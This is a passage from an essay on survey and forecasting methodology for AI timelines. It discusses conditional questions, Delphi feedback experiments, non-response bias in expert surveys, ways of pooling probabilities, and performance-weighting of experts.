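The same approach works for AI. Suppose two experts agree that a certain system has a 60% chance of arriving by 2035 if spending on computing power keeps growing, and a 25% chance if it stalls. One thinks a stall is 20% likely and the other 70%. Their overall forecasts are

$$0.8 \times 0.60 + 0.2 \times 0.25 = 53\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.3 \times 0.60 + 0.7 \times 0.25 \approx 36\%$$

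They disagree only about spending, even though they seem to disagree about AI. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional questions for a more practical reason. An official choosing a policy needs to know how it would change the chance of an event, so learning that the chance is 20% doesn't help much.

Organisers have to be careful here, since a conditional forecast is not automatically an estimate of a policy's effect. Imagine asking for the chance of a dangerous AI capability by 2035, first if governments pause AI development and then if they don't. Governments are more likely to pause if progress is alarmingly fast. One expert might hold these views:

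| How fast AI progresses | Chance of this | Chance of a pause | Capability by 2035 without a pause | Capability by 2035 with a pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 30% | 50% | 60% | 40% |
| Slow | 70% | 10% | 20% | 10% |

This expert thinks a pause would reduce the danger whether progress is fast or slow. But most of the cases in which a pause happens are cases of fast progress, so the expert's conditional forecasts are

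$$\frac{0.15 \times 0.40 + 0.07 \times 0.10}{0.22} \approx 30\% \ \text{with a pause}, \qquad \frac{0.15 \times 0.60 + 0.63 \times 0.20}{0.78} \approx 28\% \ \text{without}$$

Someone who read these as the effect of a pause would conclude that a pause makes things slightly worse. To avoid this, the organisers should describe the pause as imposed at a stated time, with everything known about AI up to then held fixed. They could ask respondents to suppose that in March 2027 the United States and China halt all training runs above a certain size for two years, and that no new warning sign prompted the halt. They should describe a regulation the same way. "If AI is strictly regulated" could mean anything from a labelling rule to a ban, so respondents need to know what the law forbids, where it applies and whether anyone enforces it.

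The 1964 war panel shows why a conditional question should give every respondent the same condition. Each member estimated the chance of a major war within ten years, then estimated it again supposing that governments vigorously pursued the measures that member favoured. The median estimate fell by 75%, but when Gordon and Helmer compared each member's two answers, the median reduction was only 25%. The two figures can differ because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people. The 25% figure better describes how much a typical member expected the measures to help, but it still mixes the effects of different policies because each member assumed a different list.

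A conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition is met. If AI development is never paused, for example, forecasts of what would happen after a pause can't be checked. Organisers should therefore include some conditions that are likely to be met, such as continued growth in computing power, as well as dramatic ones.

### One vague question, rewritten

"When will AI replace call-centre workers?" sounds clear until someone has to score it. It could refer to what AI can do, what companies buy or how many people lose their jobs. A scorable version for the United States might look like this:

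| What is being forecast | What has to happen | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | In a blind trial on 1,000 real customer calls, an AI system resolves at least as many as experienced operators do, at a lower cost per call | Three judges named in the questionnaire |
| First use | A bank with over a million customers handles all its calls for 90 days without a human operator | The same judges, from the bank's records |
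| Wide use | At least half of the 50 largest banks do this | The same judges, from a yearly survey |
| Employment | The number of customer service representatives falls below half its 2025 level | The Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| Near-term sign | The same number is at least 10% below its 2025 level at the end of 2028 | The Bureau of Labor Statistics |

For each of the first four rows, respondents would give the probability that the event happens by the end of 2028, 2032, 2040 and 2060, and the probability that it never happens. The last row needs only one probability. A continuation of the past five years' employment trend would be a baseline. The organisers could also check the answers for consistency, since the probability that half of the largest banks have dropped their operators by a given year can't be higher than the probability that at least one bank has. They could make one row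 conditional by asking for the employment forecast again, assuming that from 2028 a federal law gives every caller the right to speak to a person.

The employment row is the easiest to score, but it isn't quite what the original question was about. Many customer service representatives don't work in call centres. Employment could also fall because companies move the work abroad, so a forecaster could predict the number correctly and still be wrong about AI.

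### What precision costs

Better drafting can't entirely solve this problem. With the IQ test, Gordon and Helmer had a question that someone could settle, but it wasn't the one they had started with. People are more tempted to forget the original question when its substitute is easier to score.

Detailed rules also take up respondents' time. Gordon and Helmer feared that the "legalistic phraseology" needed for precision would repel many respondents. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that the experts on the institute's panel already took a median of 44 minutes to complete each survey. Replacing every vague question with five precise ones would either multiply that time or force the organisers to cover far fewer subjects. Tired respondents also give worse answers, and busy ones may drop out, which changes who the panel represents. Better wording would not make the experts agree, either.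 Sarma and colleagues found that people who use the same definitions and look at the same data still disagree substantially about AI.

A sensible compromise is to keep a few broad questions and find out which precise ones bear on them. Suppose an expert gives a 40% chance that by 2040 AI will do most of the work of answering customers' calls. The organisers can ask what chance she would give if the number of customer service representatives had fallen by 10% by 2028, and if it hadn't. If her answers are 60% and 35%, the near-term number matters to her forecast, and her three answers together imply that she gives the fall a 20% chance. If she would say 40% either way, the near-term question is easy to score but not worth asking, at least for her, because the answer wouldn't change her forecast.

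## Does it help to show experts each other's answers?

When the 1964 panels answered the same question more than once, their quartile range shrank to about five eighths of its original width. Gordon and Helmer called this convergence "reasonably satisfactory". But a panel's answers can converge without becoming more accurate.

Suppose three experts expect an invention in 1980, 1990 and 2000, and it arrives in 2020. Their average is 30 years too early. If the organiser shows them the average and all three adopt it, they agree perfectly and are still 30 years too early. In general, if the answers are $x_i$, their average is $\bar{x}$ and the true date is $T$, then

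$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-T)^2 = (\bar{x}-T)^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar{x})^2$$

The left side is the experts' average squared error. The last term measures their disagreement, and the term before it is the error of the group's average. Feedback can remove all of the disagreement without changing the group's error, which in this example lowers the experts' average squared error from 967 to 900. So the experts improve a little as individuals, but someone who was already going to use their average gains nothing.

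### Did the 1964 panels agree most where they were right?

The 19 items with printed medians allow a rough check. Quartile ranges usually widen as the predicted date gets further away, so the table splits the distant items by whether the range was narrower than two thirds of the predicted wait.

| Distance to the median date | Items | Quartile range | Early or about right on at least one reading |
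|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 years | 6 | 3–13 years | 6 |
| 11–20 years | 3 | 16–20 years | 1 (the other 2 are unscorable) |
| Over 20 years, close agreement | 4 | 13–20 years | 2 |
| Over 20 years, loose agreement | 6 | 20 years to open-ended | 1 |

The panels agreed most on the items they got right, but mainly because near events are easier both to agree on and to forecast. Among the distant items, closer agreement went with slightly better results, but there are only ten such items, and all three successes depend on a generous reading. Relative to how far off the forecast dates were, the panels agreed most closely on regional weather control, which nobody has achieved. Of the three panels that can be scored, the automation panel converged least and had the best record.

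For the IQ-test machine, the panel's range narrowed to exclude the right date. The third-round range, from 1985 to 2025, included 2023, the year the machine arrived, but the final range ended in 2000. The result for the item on hereditary defects depends on which treatment counts. The final median was exactly right if the gene therapy of 2000 counts, but if only the gene-editing treatment of 2023 does, this range also narrowed to exclude the right date. The organisers reworded both items during the study, so feedback may not have caused the narrowing.

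### Experiments with answers that someone could check

Testing whether feedback improved long-range forecasts would have taken decades, so Norman Dalkey of RAND tested it on questions that already had answers. In 1968 he and his colleagues paid students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles, to estimate quantities such as the number of telephones in Africa in 1965. The students answered, saw the group's median and quartiles, and answered again. *The Delphi Method: An Experimental Study of Group Opinion* (Dalkey, 1969) reports that the group's median became more accurate on 89 questions and less accurate on 51, and did not change on 80.

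Answering a second time doesn't seem to explain the improvement by itself. In two of the experiments, students answered the same questions again, 20 per experiment, without seeing anyone else's answers. Their medians improved on 13 of the 40 questions and got worse on 16.

Dalkey attributed part of the gain to who changed their answers. The "holdouts", who kept their first answers, tended to be more accurate than the "swingers", who changed theirs. For example, if the true answer is 100, and three holdouts say 110 while two swingers say 200, the average is 146. If the swingers then move halfway to that average, to 173, the new average is about 135, which is closer to the truth even though nobody has learned anything about the subject. But if the true answer is 200, the same shift makes the average less accurate.

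This kind of feedback therefore helps when the people who keep their original answers are the better-informed ones. That is plausible for a question about telephones in Africa, where a student who knows something relevant has a reason not to change their answer. But an AI researcher may also refuse to change an answer because they are publicly known for expecting AI early or late, and then the people who do revise would move towards someone who isn't better informed.

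The students' revisions also carried some information about the truth, since among answers equally far from the median, those further from the truth moved more. But distance from the median had a much stronger effect than distance from the truth.

Almanac questions differ from forecasts because their answers already exist. In *Comparison of Group Judgment Techniques with Short-Range Predictions and Almanac Questions*, Dalkey and Brown (1971) therefore had 151 students predict population figures, economic statistics and political events up to about six months ahead. They divided the students into eight groups of about 20 and gave each of the 40 questions to four groups. They could check the answers to only 32 questions, partly because some wordings didn't match anything in the published statistics.

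| Change in the group's median after feedback | Improved | Same | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions (Dalkey) | 40% | 36% | 23% |
| Short-range predictions (Dalkey and Brown) | 35% | 54% | 11% |

When the median prediction changed, it moved closer to the truth about three times in four, but the improvement was small. In the groups that gave single estimates, the typical median was wrong by a factor of about 2.7 before feedback and 2.6 after. The ratio of error to spread rose on 29 of the 32 questions, typically by a factor of 1.8. Since the errors barely changed, the spread must have fallen to a little over half its original size, similar to the convergence of the 1964 panels. Dalkey and Brown called this "overconvergence".

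This matters because the more the students disagreed before feedback, the further off their medians tended to be, with a correlation of 0.63 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). After feedback, a given spread went with a larger error than before. Readers who judge a final Delphi answer by how closely the panel agrees will therefore trust it too much.

### Sackman's attack and the replies

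Sackman argued in 1974 that Delphi manufactures its consensus. He compared it with a 1930s experiment in which the psychologist Muzafer Sherif showed people a single fixed point of light in a dark room. The light seemed to drift because they had nothing to judge its position against. People who called out their estimates of the drift in groups of two or three soon converged on a common figure. Sackman thought the median similarly gave Delphi panellists a "correct" answer to converge on, and that those who still disagreed by the third or fourth round knew that holding out might mean another tedious questionnaire for everyone.

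The comparison goes too far for questions people know something about, because Dalkey's students moved towards the truth more often than away from it. It fits better for questions like when telepathy will come into use. The 1964 procedure also gave panellists a practical reason to conform. Only members with outlying dates had to explain their answers, so a busy member could save work by moving towards the middle.

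Gordon and Helmer had partly anticipated this criticism. They wrote that their method replaced the pressure of a meeting with a "milder form of anonymous social pressure", and they admitted that they should have pressed harder for the reasons behind minority opinions and let the panel criticise them. Sackman also complained that Delphi organisers rarely report how widely the first answers were spread, but Gordon and Helmer's appendix includes graphs of the medians and quartiles from successive rounds for the repeated questions.

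Sackman also thought the questions were too vague to have clear answers, and that Delphi encourages snap judgments. When he timed himself on a 207-item questionnaire, he spent 19 seconds on each item. Dalkey had found that students answered almanac questions most accurately when they had about 30 seconds, but warned that estimating dates for new technologies might take longer.

Sackman also disputed the evidence that Delphi groups are more accurate than meetings. In Robert Campbell's 1966 dissertation, Delphi groups had been more accurate than ordinary groups on 13 of 16 economic forecasts and less accurate on two. Sackman objected that the ordinary groups were poor examples of real committees because they had no leader and had to discuss each item for a fixed time. He also cited a study in which people meeting face to face did substantially better than a Delphi group on a complicated software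 estimate. These are fair objections to the comparison with meetings, but they don't affect Dalkey's comparison of the same group before and after feedback.

In 1975 the journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* devoted a whole issue to responses to Sackman's critique. O'Brien (1978), in *The Delphi Technique and Educational Planning*, reports that Helmer called it a "singularly vituperative attack" based almost entirely on misconception, but accepted that Delphi deserved many criticisms and needed more research. Another reviewer, Twiss, thought Sackman's conclusions lacked empirical support. O'Brien concluded that the method's validity had still not been established after 25 years of use.

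Gordon later defended Delphi on different grounds, arguing that it is valuable for the ideas it produces, whether or not the panel agrees. Planners can read the arguments for the extreme positions and judge for themselves. This answers the charge of manufactured consensus but gives up the claim that later rounds produce better dates. An organiser who takes this view has no reason to publish only the last round.

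### What the later experiments add

*The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviewed the experiments to date. Delphi groups did better than "statistical groups", whose members' separate answers are simply combined, in 12 studies, worse in two, and tied in two. They did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, worse in one, and tied in two. The review found no consistent evidence that Delphi was better than other structured group methods.

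If feedback made no difference, a record of at least 12 wins in 14 would occur by luck less than 1% of the time. But a count of wins doesn't show how large they were or which part of the procedure produced them. In Dalkey and Brown's experiment, the gain was tiny. The journal's *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique* points out that there are few validation studies and that they often omit the relevant conditions.

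Many of these experiments also differ from a real Delphi, a problem Rowe, Wright and a colleague had already raised in *Delphi: A reevaluation of research and theory* (1991). For example, students who see only a median learn little more than what other people think, whereas experts in a well-run Delphi can also learn why they think it.

Early evidence on sharing reasons was discouraging. Dalkey had one group of students write reasons for their outlying answers and showed these to the whole group. Their answers improved no more than those of a group that saw only numbers. Rowe and Wright got a more encouraging result in a forecasting experiment published in 1996. One group saw a statistical summary of the forecasts, another saw the reasons behind them, and a third answered again with no feedback. People who saw reasons changed their forecasts least, but when they did change them, the new forecasts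 tended to be better, as we would hope if only good arguments change people's minds.

In *Judgment change during Delphi-like procedures* (2005), Rowe and Wright investigated how the majority, expertise and confidence influence whether panellists change their minds. Dalkey's results suggest that confidence is a poor guide to which individuals to follow, because the students who rated themselves highest were no more accurate than the whole group. The group's average self-rating was more useful, because groups made smaller errors on the questions they felt surer about.

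New facts helped far more than other people's opinions. In another series of almanac experiments, summarised by Dalkey and Brown, some groups received a relevant fact before answering again. Their typical error fell from a factor of 3.6 to 2.2, while the error in comparison groups without the fact fell only from 3.3 to 3.1.

### Teams that argue

Forecasting tournaments provide evidence from people who worked much harder than Dalkey's students. In 2011 the Good Judgment Project, co-led by Philip Tetlock, began entering thousands of volunteers in a tournament on forecasting world politics, funded by the US intelligence agencies. It randomly assigned some to work alone, some to work alone but see how others had answered, and some to online teams that could share information and argue. In the first year the teams were 23% more accurate than people working alone. They also did better than the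 people who saw others' forecasts but couldn't discuss them.

So discussion can help more than numbers alone. But most of the questions resolved within a year, so team members, unlike people arguing about the year 2047, regularly found out whose arguments had been right.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is closer to the problem AI surveys face. Its superforecasters and specialists first forecast alone, then discussed their forecasts within their own group, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. The organisers rewarded persuasive explanations as well as accurate forecasts. After four months and millions of words, the two groups had barely converged. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at about 0.4%, and the median AI specialist put it at 3%.

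The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in 2023 with 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI. The worried group gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.12%. Neither group moved substantially towards the other in eight weeks of discussion. The participants also looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and whose answers would change their minds, but they expected the answer to one of the best questions to close only about 5% of the gap.

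A few questionnaires narrowed the 1964 panels' range by three eighths, but months of argument failed to bring these two camps together. One likely reason is that few of the 1964 panellists had a firm opinion about most of their items, so the median gave them useful information. The AI forecasters had thought about their question for years, and they knew that the other side had too. Rewording and changes of membership may also account for some of the narrowing in 1964. A lack of convergence isn't necessarily a failure, because if the superforecasters and specialists had all moved to 1.5%, readers would have seen a consensus that neither camp's arguments supported.

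### Feedback for an AI survey

The AI Impacts surveys have a single round, so respondents don't see each other's answers before giving their own, although they may have read earlier results. A second round is worth adding only if it gives respondents something more useful than the group's median. The organisers should first present facts, such as what current systems can already do and how quickly earlier systems went from failing a benchmark to passing it. Next, they should share the reasons behind the forecasts. They should ask everyone for a reason, including people in the middle of the range, and give early and late forecasts equal space. They should show the group's numbers last, if at all.

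There is little direct evidence that any of this feedback improves forecasts decades ahead, so a large survey should test it. After everyone has answered alone, the organisers could randomly divide the respondents into four groups. One group would answer again without feedback, and the other three would each first see one of the following: facts, reasons, or the median and quartiles. All four would answer some questions that resolve within two years, which would show whether any kind of feedback reduced the errors. The comparison should include only people who answered both rounds, so that dropouts don't look like changes of mind.

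Organisers should store every respondent's original answers before showing any feedback, and later publish them without names, because nobody can recover an independent opinion once the respondent has seen the median. The original answers also preserve early disagreement, which was a sign of large errors in Dalkey and Brown's experiment, and they let later scorers check whether feedback helped. Gordon and Helmer printed three rounds of results for the IQ-test machine. If they had kept only the last round, nobody would know that the wider range from the round before had included the right date.

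## Who should be asked, and how should their answers be combined?

Slightly over half of the people who took part in the 1964 study worked for RAND or advised it. Colleagues read the same papers and hear the same arguments, so they tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of any two people have a correlation of $\rho$, averaging the answers of $n$ people reduces the random error only as much as averaging

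$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

people whose errors are unrelated. With a correlation of 0.2, the 42 people from RAND's circle were worth fewer than five independent forecasters.

The same limit applies to large surveys. As $n$ grows, $n_{\text{eff}}$ approaches $1/\rho$, so at a correlation of 0.2 even the 2,778 researchers who answered the 2023 AI Impacts survey would be equivalent to only about five independent respondents. Nobody knows the real correlation. A bigger sample mainly gives a more precise measure of what a field believes. Adding people with different training is more likely to make the forecast accurate than adding more people with the same training.

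Gordon and Helmer worried more about panelists' competence. They conceded that less informed members had diluted the best-informed members' answers, and that accepting volunteers from other panels had made this slightly worse. One respondent wrote that a single expert's opinion would be better than several diluted by a crowd of incompetent guessers.

### Where AI surveys find their experts

AI Impacts and *Forecasting AI Progress* invited people who had published at leading conferences. That is a clear selection rule, but a good paper on one technique doesn't show that its author can forecast the whole field. The Forecasting Research Institute built its expert panel from people whom policymakers would be likely to consult. Superforecasters have a proven record, but mostly on political questions that resolved within a year.

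Most people on any of these lists don't reply. If a share $r$ of them do, the average answer of the whole list is

$$\bar{y} = r\,\bar{y}_{\text{replied}} + (1-r)\,\bar{y}_{\text{silent}}$$

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 15% of those asked replied. If they gave an event a 20% chance on average, and those who didn't reply would have said 10%, the average for the whole field would be 11.5%. A low response rate doesn't bias the average if the two groups think alike.

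Survey organisers rarely know what non-respondents think, so they usually compare the two groups' backgrounds. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* compared 406 respondents with a random sample of 399 non-respondents and found small differences in citations, seniority, gender and country. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* describes the same result less favourably, noting that respondents had spent less time in the field and had fewer citations, and that researchers like this tended to expect AI sooner. In the 2019 survey, men made up 91% of respondents and 89% of non-respondents, and *Forecasting AI Progress* reports no worrying response bias overall.

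Grace and colleagues also found no evidence of strong bias in who responded to their 2023 survey. They sent at least four reminders and described the topic only as the future of AI progress, which should have attracted fewer people with strong views about risk. However, their emails linked to the earlier surveys, which many researchers had heard of by then.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, refused to answer Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire, which he called biased and a waste of time. To find out what non-respondents thought, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 at random and pressed them by personal email to answer. Only three did, and all three expected human-level machines earlier than the average for their group. Dreyfus's refusal would suggest the opposite, but the 25 who still didn't answer may have included the sceptics.

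The Forecasting Research Institute's panel had a clearer imbalance. People with ties to Effective Altruism, a movement with a strong interest in the dangers of AI, made up 14% of those invited and 28% of those who replied. For employees of the leading AI laboratories, the shares were 18% and 8%. The institute gave more weight to under-represented groups so that the respondents roughly matched the invitation list, and its headline results barely changed.

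This is reassuring about the characteristics the institute measured. But weighting works only if the laboratory employees who replied think like those who didn't, and only 57 of the 1,640 people from industry on the institute's list took part. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), which surveyed 111 AI experts, has a similar weakness. Its author warns that people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond, and could calculate a response rate only for those who heard about the survey by email.

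### Would a different kind of expert give a different answer?

Even if everyone surveyed responded, the results would still reflect who had chosen to enter the field. Reweighting respondents to match the field doesn't remove that bias. Comparing answers from different professions is a better way to check for it.

For timelines, profession seems to matter little. In a 2017 survey by Toby Walsh, which *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* cites, the median year given for a 50% chance was 2065 among roboticists and 2061 among AI experts. On the institute's panel, the differences between computer scientists, economists, company staff and policy researchers were small and rarely statistically significant, and superforecasters expected only slightly less progress. With about 70 to 120 people in each professional group, moderate differences could have gone undetected. Still, the four-year gap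 in Walsh's survey is small compared with the 69 years between the forecast for every task and the forecast for every occupation.

Estimates of danger depend much more on who answers. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that specialists in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament were more pessimistic than superforecasters, especially about AI. Anyone who quotes a single number from that tournament is in effect choosing between the two groups.

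Sarma and colleagues recommend bringing in econometricians, cognitive scientists and historians of technology, who might question assumptions that AI researchers share. They also want forecasting institutions to be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. A survey can still include company staff, who know about unpublished work, as long as it reports their answers separately.

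### Four ways to combine probabilities

Suppose five experts give an event probabilities of 2%, 5%, 10%, 30% and 60%. The median is 10%. The arithmetic mean is

$$\bar{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i = \frac{2+5+10+30+60}{5} = 21.4\%$$

A third method averages odds instead of probabilities. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so 60% corresponds to odds of 1.5. The geometric mean multiplies the $n$ odds together and takes the $n$th root:

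$$o_G = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\right)^{1/n} \approx 0.150, \qquad p_G = \frac{o_G}{1+o_G} \approx 13.1\%$$

**Extremising** pushes the result further from 50% by raising the pooled odds to a power $a$ above one. With $a = 1.5$,

$$p_E = \frac{o_G^{\,a}}{1+o_G^{\,a}} \approx \frac{0.058}{1.058} \approx 5.5\%$$

| Rule | Result | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10% | Some answers may be careless or extreme |
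| Arithmetic mean | 21.4% | One expert may be right, and nobody knows which |
| Geometric mean of odds | 13.1% | The experts have similar information but make random errors in judging the odds |
| Extremised, power 1.5 | 5.5% | Each expert has some evidence that the others lack, and 50% is a sensible starting point |

The same five answers can therefore produce a headline figure of 5.5% or one almost four times as high. The median would stay at 10% even if the most worried expert said 99% instead of 60%. The mean depends heavily on high answers, and here the two highest make up 84% of the total. The mean may therefore suit someone who has to prepare for an unlikely disaster and doesn't want a majority to outweigh a warning.

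The geometric mean of odds is very sensitive to answers near zero. If the most sceptical expert had said 0.01% instead of 2%, the arithmetic mean would fall only to 21.0%, but the geometric mean would fall to 4.9%. A single answer of zero makes the geometric mean zero.

An example with two forecasters shows the reason for extremising. Suppose an event starts with even odds, and two forecasters with separate evidence each conclude that it is 80% likely. Each forecaster's evidence multiplies the odds by four. Someone who knew both pieces of evidence would multiply the odds by 16 and reach 94%, while averaging leaves the answer at 80%. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* cites a proof that averaging well-calibrated forecasts produces a miscalibrated one. But if both forecasters had read the same article, 80% would be right and extremising would count the article twice.

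The usual formula also treats 50% as the starting point, which makes little sense for rare events. If $b$ is the odds that everyone would give before seeing any special evidence, a more general version is

$$\log o = \log b + a\,(\log o_G - \log b)$$

With a starting probability of 10% and the same power of 1.5, the five experts' pooled figure rises from 13.1% to 14.9% instead of falling to 5.5%. Their answers are on balance higher than 10%, so if they have separate evidence, it supports a higher probability.

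Tetlock and colleagues tested a more sophisticated method of this kind, the Regularized Bayesian Aggregator, on old forecasts about world politics. It was more accurate than simple averaging for events 5 and 10 years ahead, but slightly less accurate at 25 years. They suggest that specialists had useful private knowledge about the nearer events, but their disagreements about distant ones were mostly noise. The aggregator had an unfair advantage because it started from how often the events happened, which nobody knew when the forecasters answered.

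Researchers have no agreed starting probability for AI timelines, and they share most of their evidence because they read the same papers and try the same models. I would therefore not extremise the headline figure of an AI survey.

### Medians that hide a divided panel

A panel's median date can be one that almost nobody on the panel expects. Suppose nine experts are asked for the year by which an event is 50% likely to have happened. Five answer 2029, 2030, 2031, 2033 and 2060, and the other four answer "never". The median is 2060, although only one expert gave a date near it. It would still be 2060 if the four had answered 2065 instead of "never".

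The science panel's median forecast for a brain–computer link was 2020, with quartiles of 1990 and "never". Gordon and Helmer heard the complaint that medians work against forecasters with far-out views, who may turn out to be right. They thought this was partly justified, but argued that such forecasters could still persuade the others by giving reasons.

Asking for the probability that an event will happen by a fixed year makes a split easier to see. If the four experts with early dates give the event a 90% chance by 2035 and the other five give it 5%, the median is 5% and the mean is 43%. Neither describes the panel well, but the large gap between them is a reason to look at the individual answers.

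The institute's panel has real splits like this. When it asked whether AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, a quarter of the experts put the chance above 81% and another quarter put it below 30%. When experts also give ranges, organisers can separate their disagreement from their individual doubts:

$$\text{total variance} = \text{average variance within each forecast} + \text{variance between the experts' average forecasts}$$

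Individual experts' doubt accounted for 49% of the total uncertainty, and disagreement among experts for 51%, across the questions where the institute could measure both. A chart showing only the spread of the experts' medians would therefore leave out about half of the uncertainty.

Medians also may not add up to 100% when experts divide probability among several scenarios. Suppose one expert gives slow, moderate and rapid progress probabilities of 60, 30 and 10%, a second gives 10, 60 and 30%, and a third gives 30, 10 and 60%. The median for each scenario is 30%, so the medians add up to 90%. The institute reports means for such questions because they always add up to 100%.

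### Letting experts rate themselves

If some members know more than others, their answers can be given more weight. Gordon and Helmer suggested that members might answer every question and rate their own competence on each. They saw that the ratings would be hard to compare, since one person's 4 out of 5 may be another's 2.

Later tests gave little support for choosing individuals by their self-ratings. A group's average self-rating was a better guide to accuracy in Dalkey's experiments, and Dalkey and Brown found that it was more closely related to accuracy for short-range predictions than for almanac questions. Average self-ratings may therefore help readers decide which of a panel's forecasts to trust, even if individual ratings can't identify the best forecaster. Weighting answers by self-rating could also bias the result toward optimism, because the specialists in Tichy's surveys who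 claimed the most knowledge were also the most optimistic.

Tying the rating to something factual may help. In 1997 Tetlock told forecasters to claim expertise on a topic only if they had written articles or other analyses about it. The people who met that test were more accurate than the others about the spread of nuclear weapons, but not about changes to national borders.

### Weighting experts by a test

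Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft University of Technology, developed a method that replaces self-ratings with a test. Besides the questions of interest, each expert answers calibration questions, usually ten or more, whose true values the analysts know or will soon learn. For every quantity, the expert gives a 5% value, a median and a 95% value. If an expert is well calibrated, about one of 20 true values should fall below the 5% value, nine between the 5% value and the median, nine between the median and the 95% value, and one above the 95% value.

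The calibration score $C$ is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by luck. The information score $I$ is higher for narrower ranges, so an expert can't earn a large weight by giving enormous ones. In outline, expert $e$ receives the weight

$$w_e \propto C_e \times I_e \ \text{ if } C_e \ge \alpha, \qquad w_e = 0 \ \text{ otherwise}$$

where $\alpha$ is a minimum score that the analysts usually choose to make the combined forecast do as well as possible on the calibration questions.

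The weights can be very unequal. An expert whose answers fit the expected pattern exactly has a calibration score of 1, while one whose ranges miss 10 of 20 values, five on each side, scores about 0.0001 and in practice has no influence. The combined answer of a ten-person panel may therefore depend on only two of its experts.

In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke examined 33 studies that had used the method. Performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of them, but this was not a fair test because the same questions had been used to set the weights. They then cross-validated the method by setting the weights with 80% of the calibration questions and testing them on the rest. Performance weights had the better overall score in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by luck about once in a thousand times.

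However, the weighted forecasts were less well calibrated on the new questions than the equally weighted ones. They scored better overall because their ranges were much narrower. A planner who mainly wants to avoid surprises might reasonably prefer the wider ranges of the equally weighted forecasts.

Robert Clemen, a decision analyst, had found a weaker advantage in 2008. He left out one calibration question at a time in 14 studies, and performance weights beat equal weights in nine, which luck could easily explain. Cooke objected that this procedure was unfair because dropping a question an expert got wrong raises that expert's weight just before the test on that question. In 2015 Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe, a co-author of the 1999 review of Delphi experiments, argued that unequal weights are unlikely to help much because expertise is hard to measure.

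Their argument applies strongly to AI. Good calibration questions would be about next year's benchmark scores or spending, and someone who forecasts those well may have no better idea than others of when machines will outperform people at everything. Weighting also can't correct a mistake the whole panel shares. For example, both specialists and superforecasters gave AI a low chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

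### Does a good short-range record last 25 years?

Tetlock collected forecasts from 13 specialists and well-informed generalists in 1988 and from 34 in 1997. They estimated the probability that each of 21 countries or other groups would test a nuclear weapon and declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also answered 40 questions about secessions and border changes. Participants spent only about a minute on each country.

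The last of the 25-year forecasts came due in 2022. The table gives average Brier scores. The baseline forecast was always the frequency with which the events actually happened, so it used information no forecaster had.

| Topic | Forecasters | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons | Others | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
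| Nuclear weapons | Baseline | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders | Specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders | Others | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders | Baseline | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

On nuclear weapons, specialists were more accurate than the others at both five and 25 years. At 25 years, they gave an average probability of 72% to events that happened and 9% to those that didn't, compared with 52% and 13% for the others. On borders, specialists had no advantage over any time span, and everyone's accuracy fell faster with time than it did on nuclear weapons.

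In *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply to commentators, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) measured the chance that forecasters had given a higher probability to an event that happened than to one that didn't. Guessing would score 0.5. The nuclear specialists' score fell only from 0.98 at five years to 0.97 at 25, while the generalists' fell from 0.93 to 0.89. On borders, the scores fell from about 0.86 to 0.75.

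The results suggest that a short-range advantage can last, but they are weaker evidence than they appear for three reasons. Every nuclear success came from India, Pakistan or North Korea. The forecasts also overlap. Pakistan tested its weapons in 1998, so anyone who gave it a high probability in 1997 earned credit at 5, 10 and 25 years for the same judgment. And the results compare groups on two topics, so they don't show that the individuals who did best at five years also did best at 25.

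Sceptics can also object that the questions were chosen to give forecasters a chance, and Tetlock and colleagues agree that they deliberately picked things that change slowly. They also checked whether the specialists had been lucky that Iran didn't build a bomb. Counting Iran as a nuclear power slightly increased the specialists' advantage, because they had given that outcome a 52% chance and the generalists had given it 46%.

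Daniel Treisman, one of the commentators, suggested that the topics differed because expertise should help most when events follow regular causes that aren't obvious to everyone. A country needs certain materials, skills and motives to build a bomb, and specialists know which countries have them. Borders change for so many different reasons that expertise helps less.

Forecasting AI timelines probably involves both kinds of question. Computing power and spending follow fairly regular trends, and specialists may well have a lasting advantage in forecasting them. Nobody knows what it would take for machines to outperform people at every task, so a good record of forecasting chips or test scores is weaker evidence of skill at forecasting when that will happen.

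Even a reliable forecasting record may not settle an argument about the distant future. In 1997 the nuclear specialists gave a 5% chance that a nuclear weapon would be used in combat within ten years, while the others gave 13%, and the specialists scored better. But the two groups gave almost the same chance of use within a hundred years, 40% and 42%, so knowing which group had the better record barely changes that forecast.

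### What a timeline survey should publish

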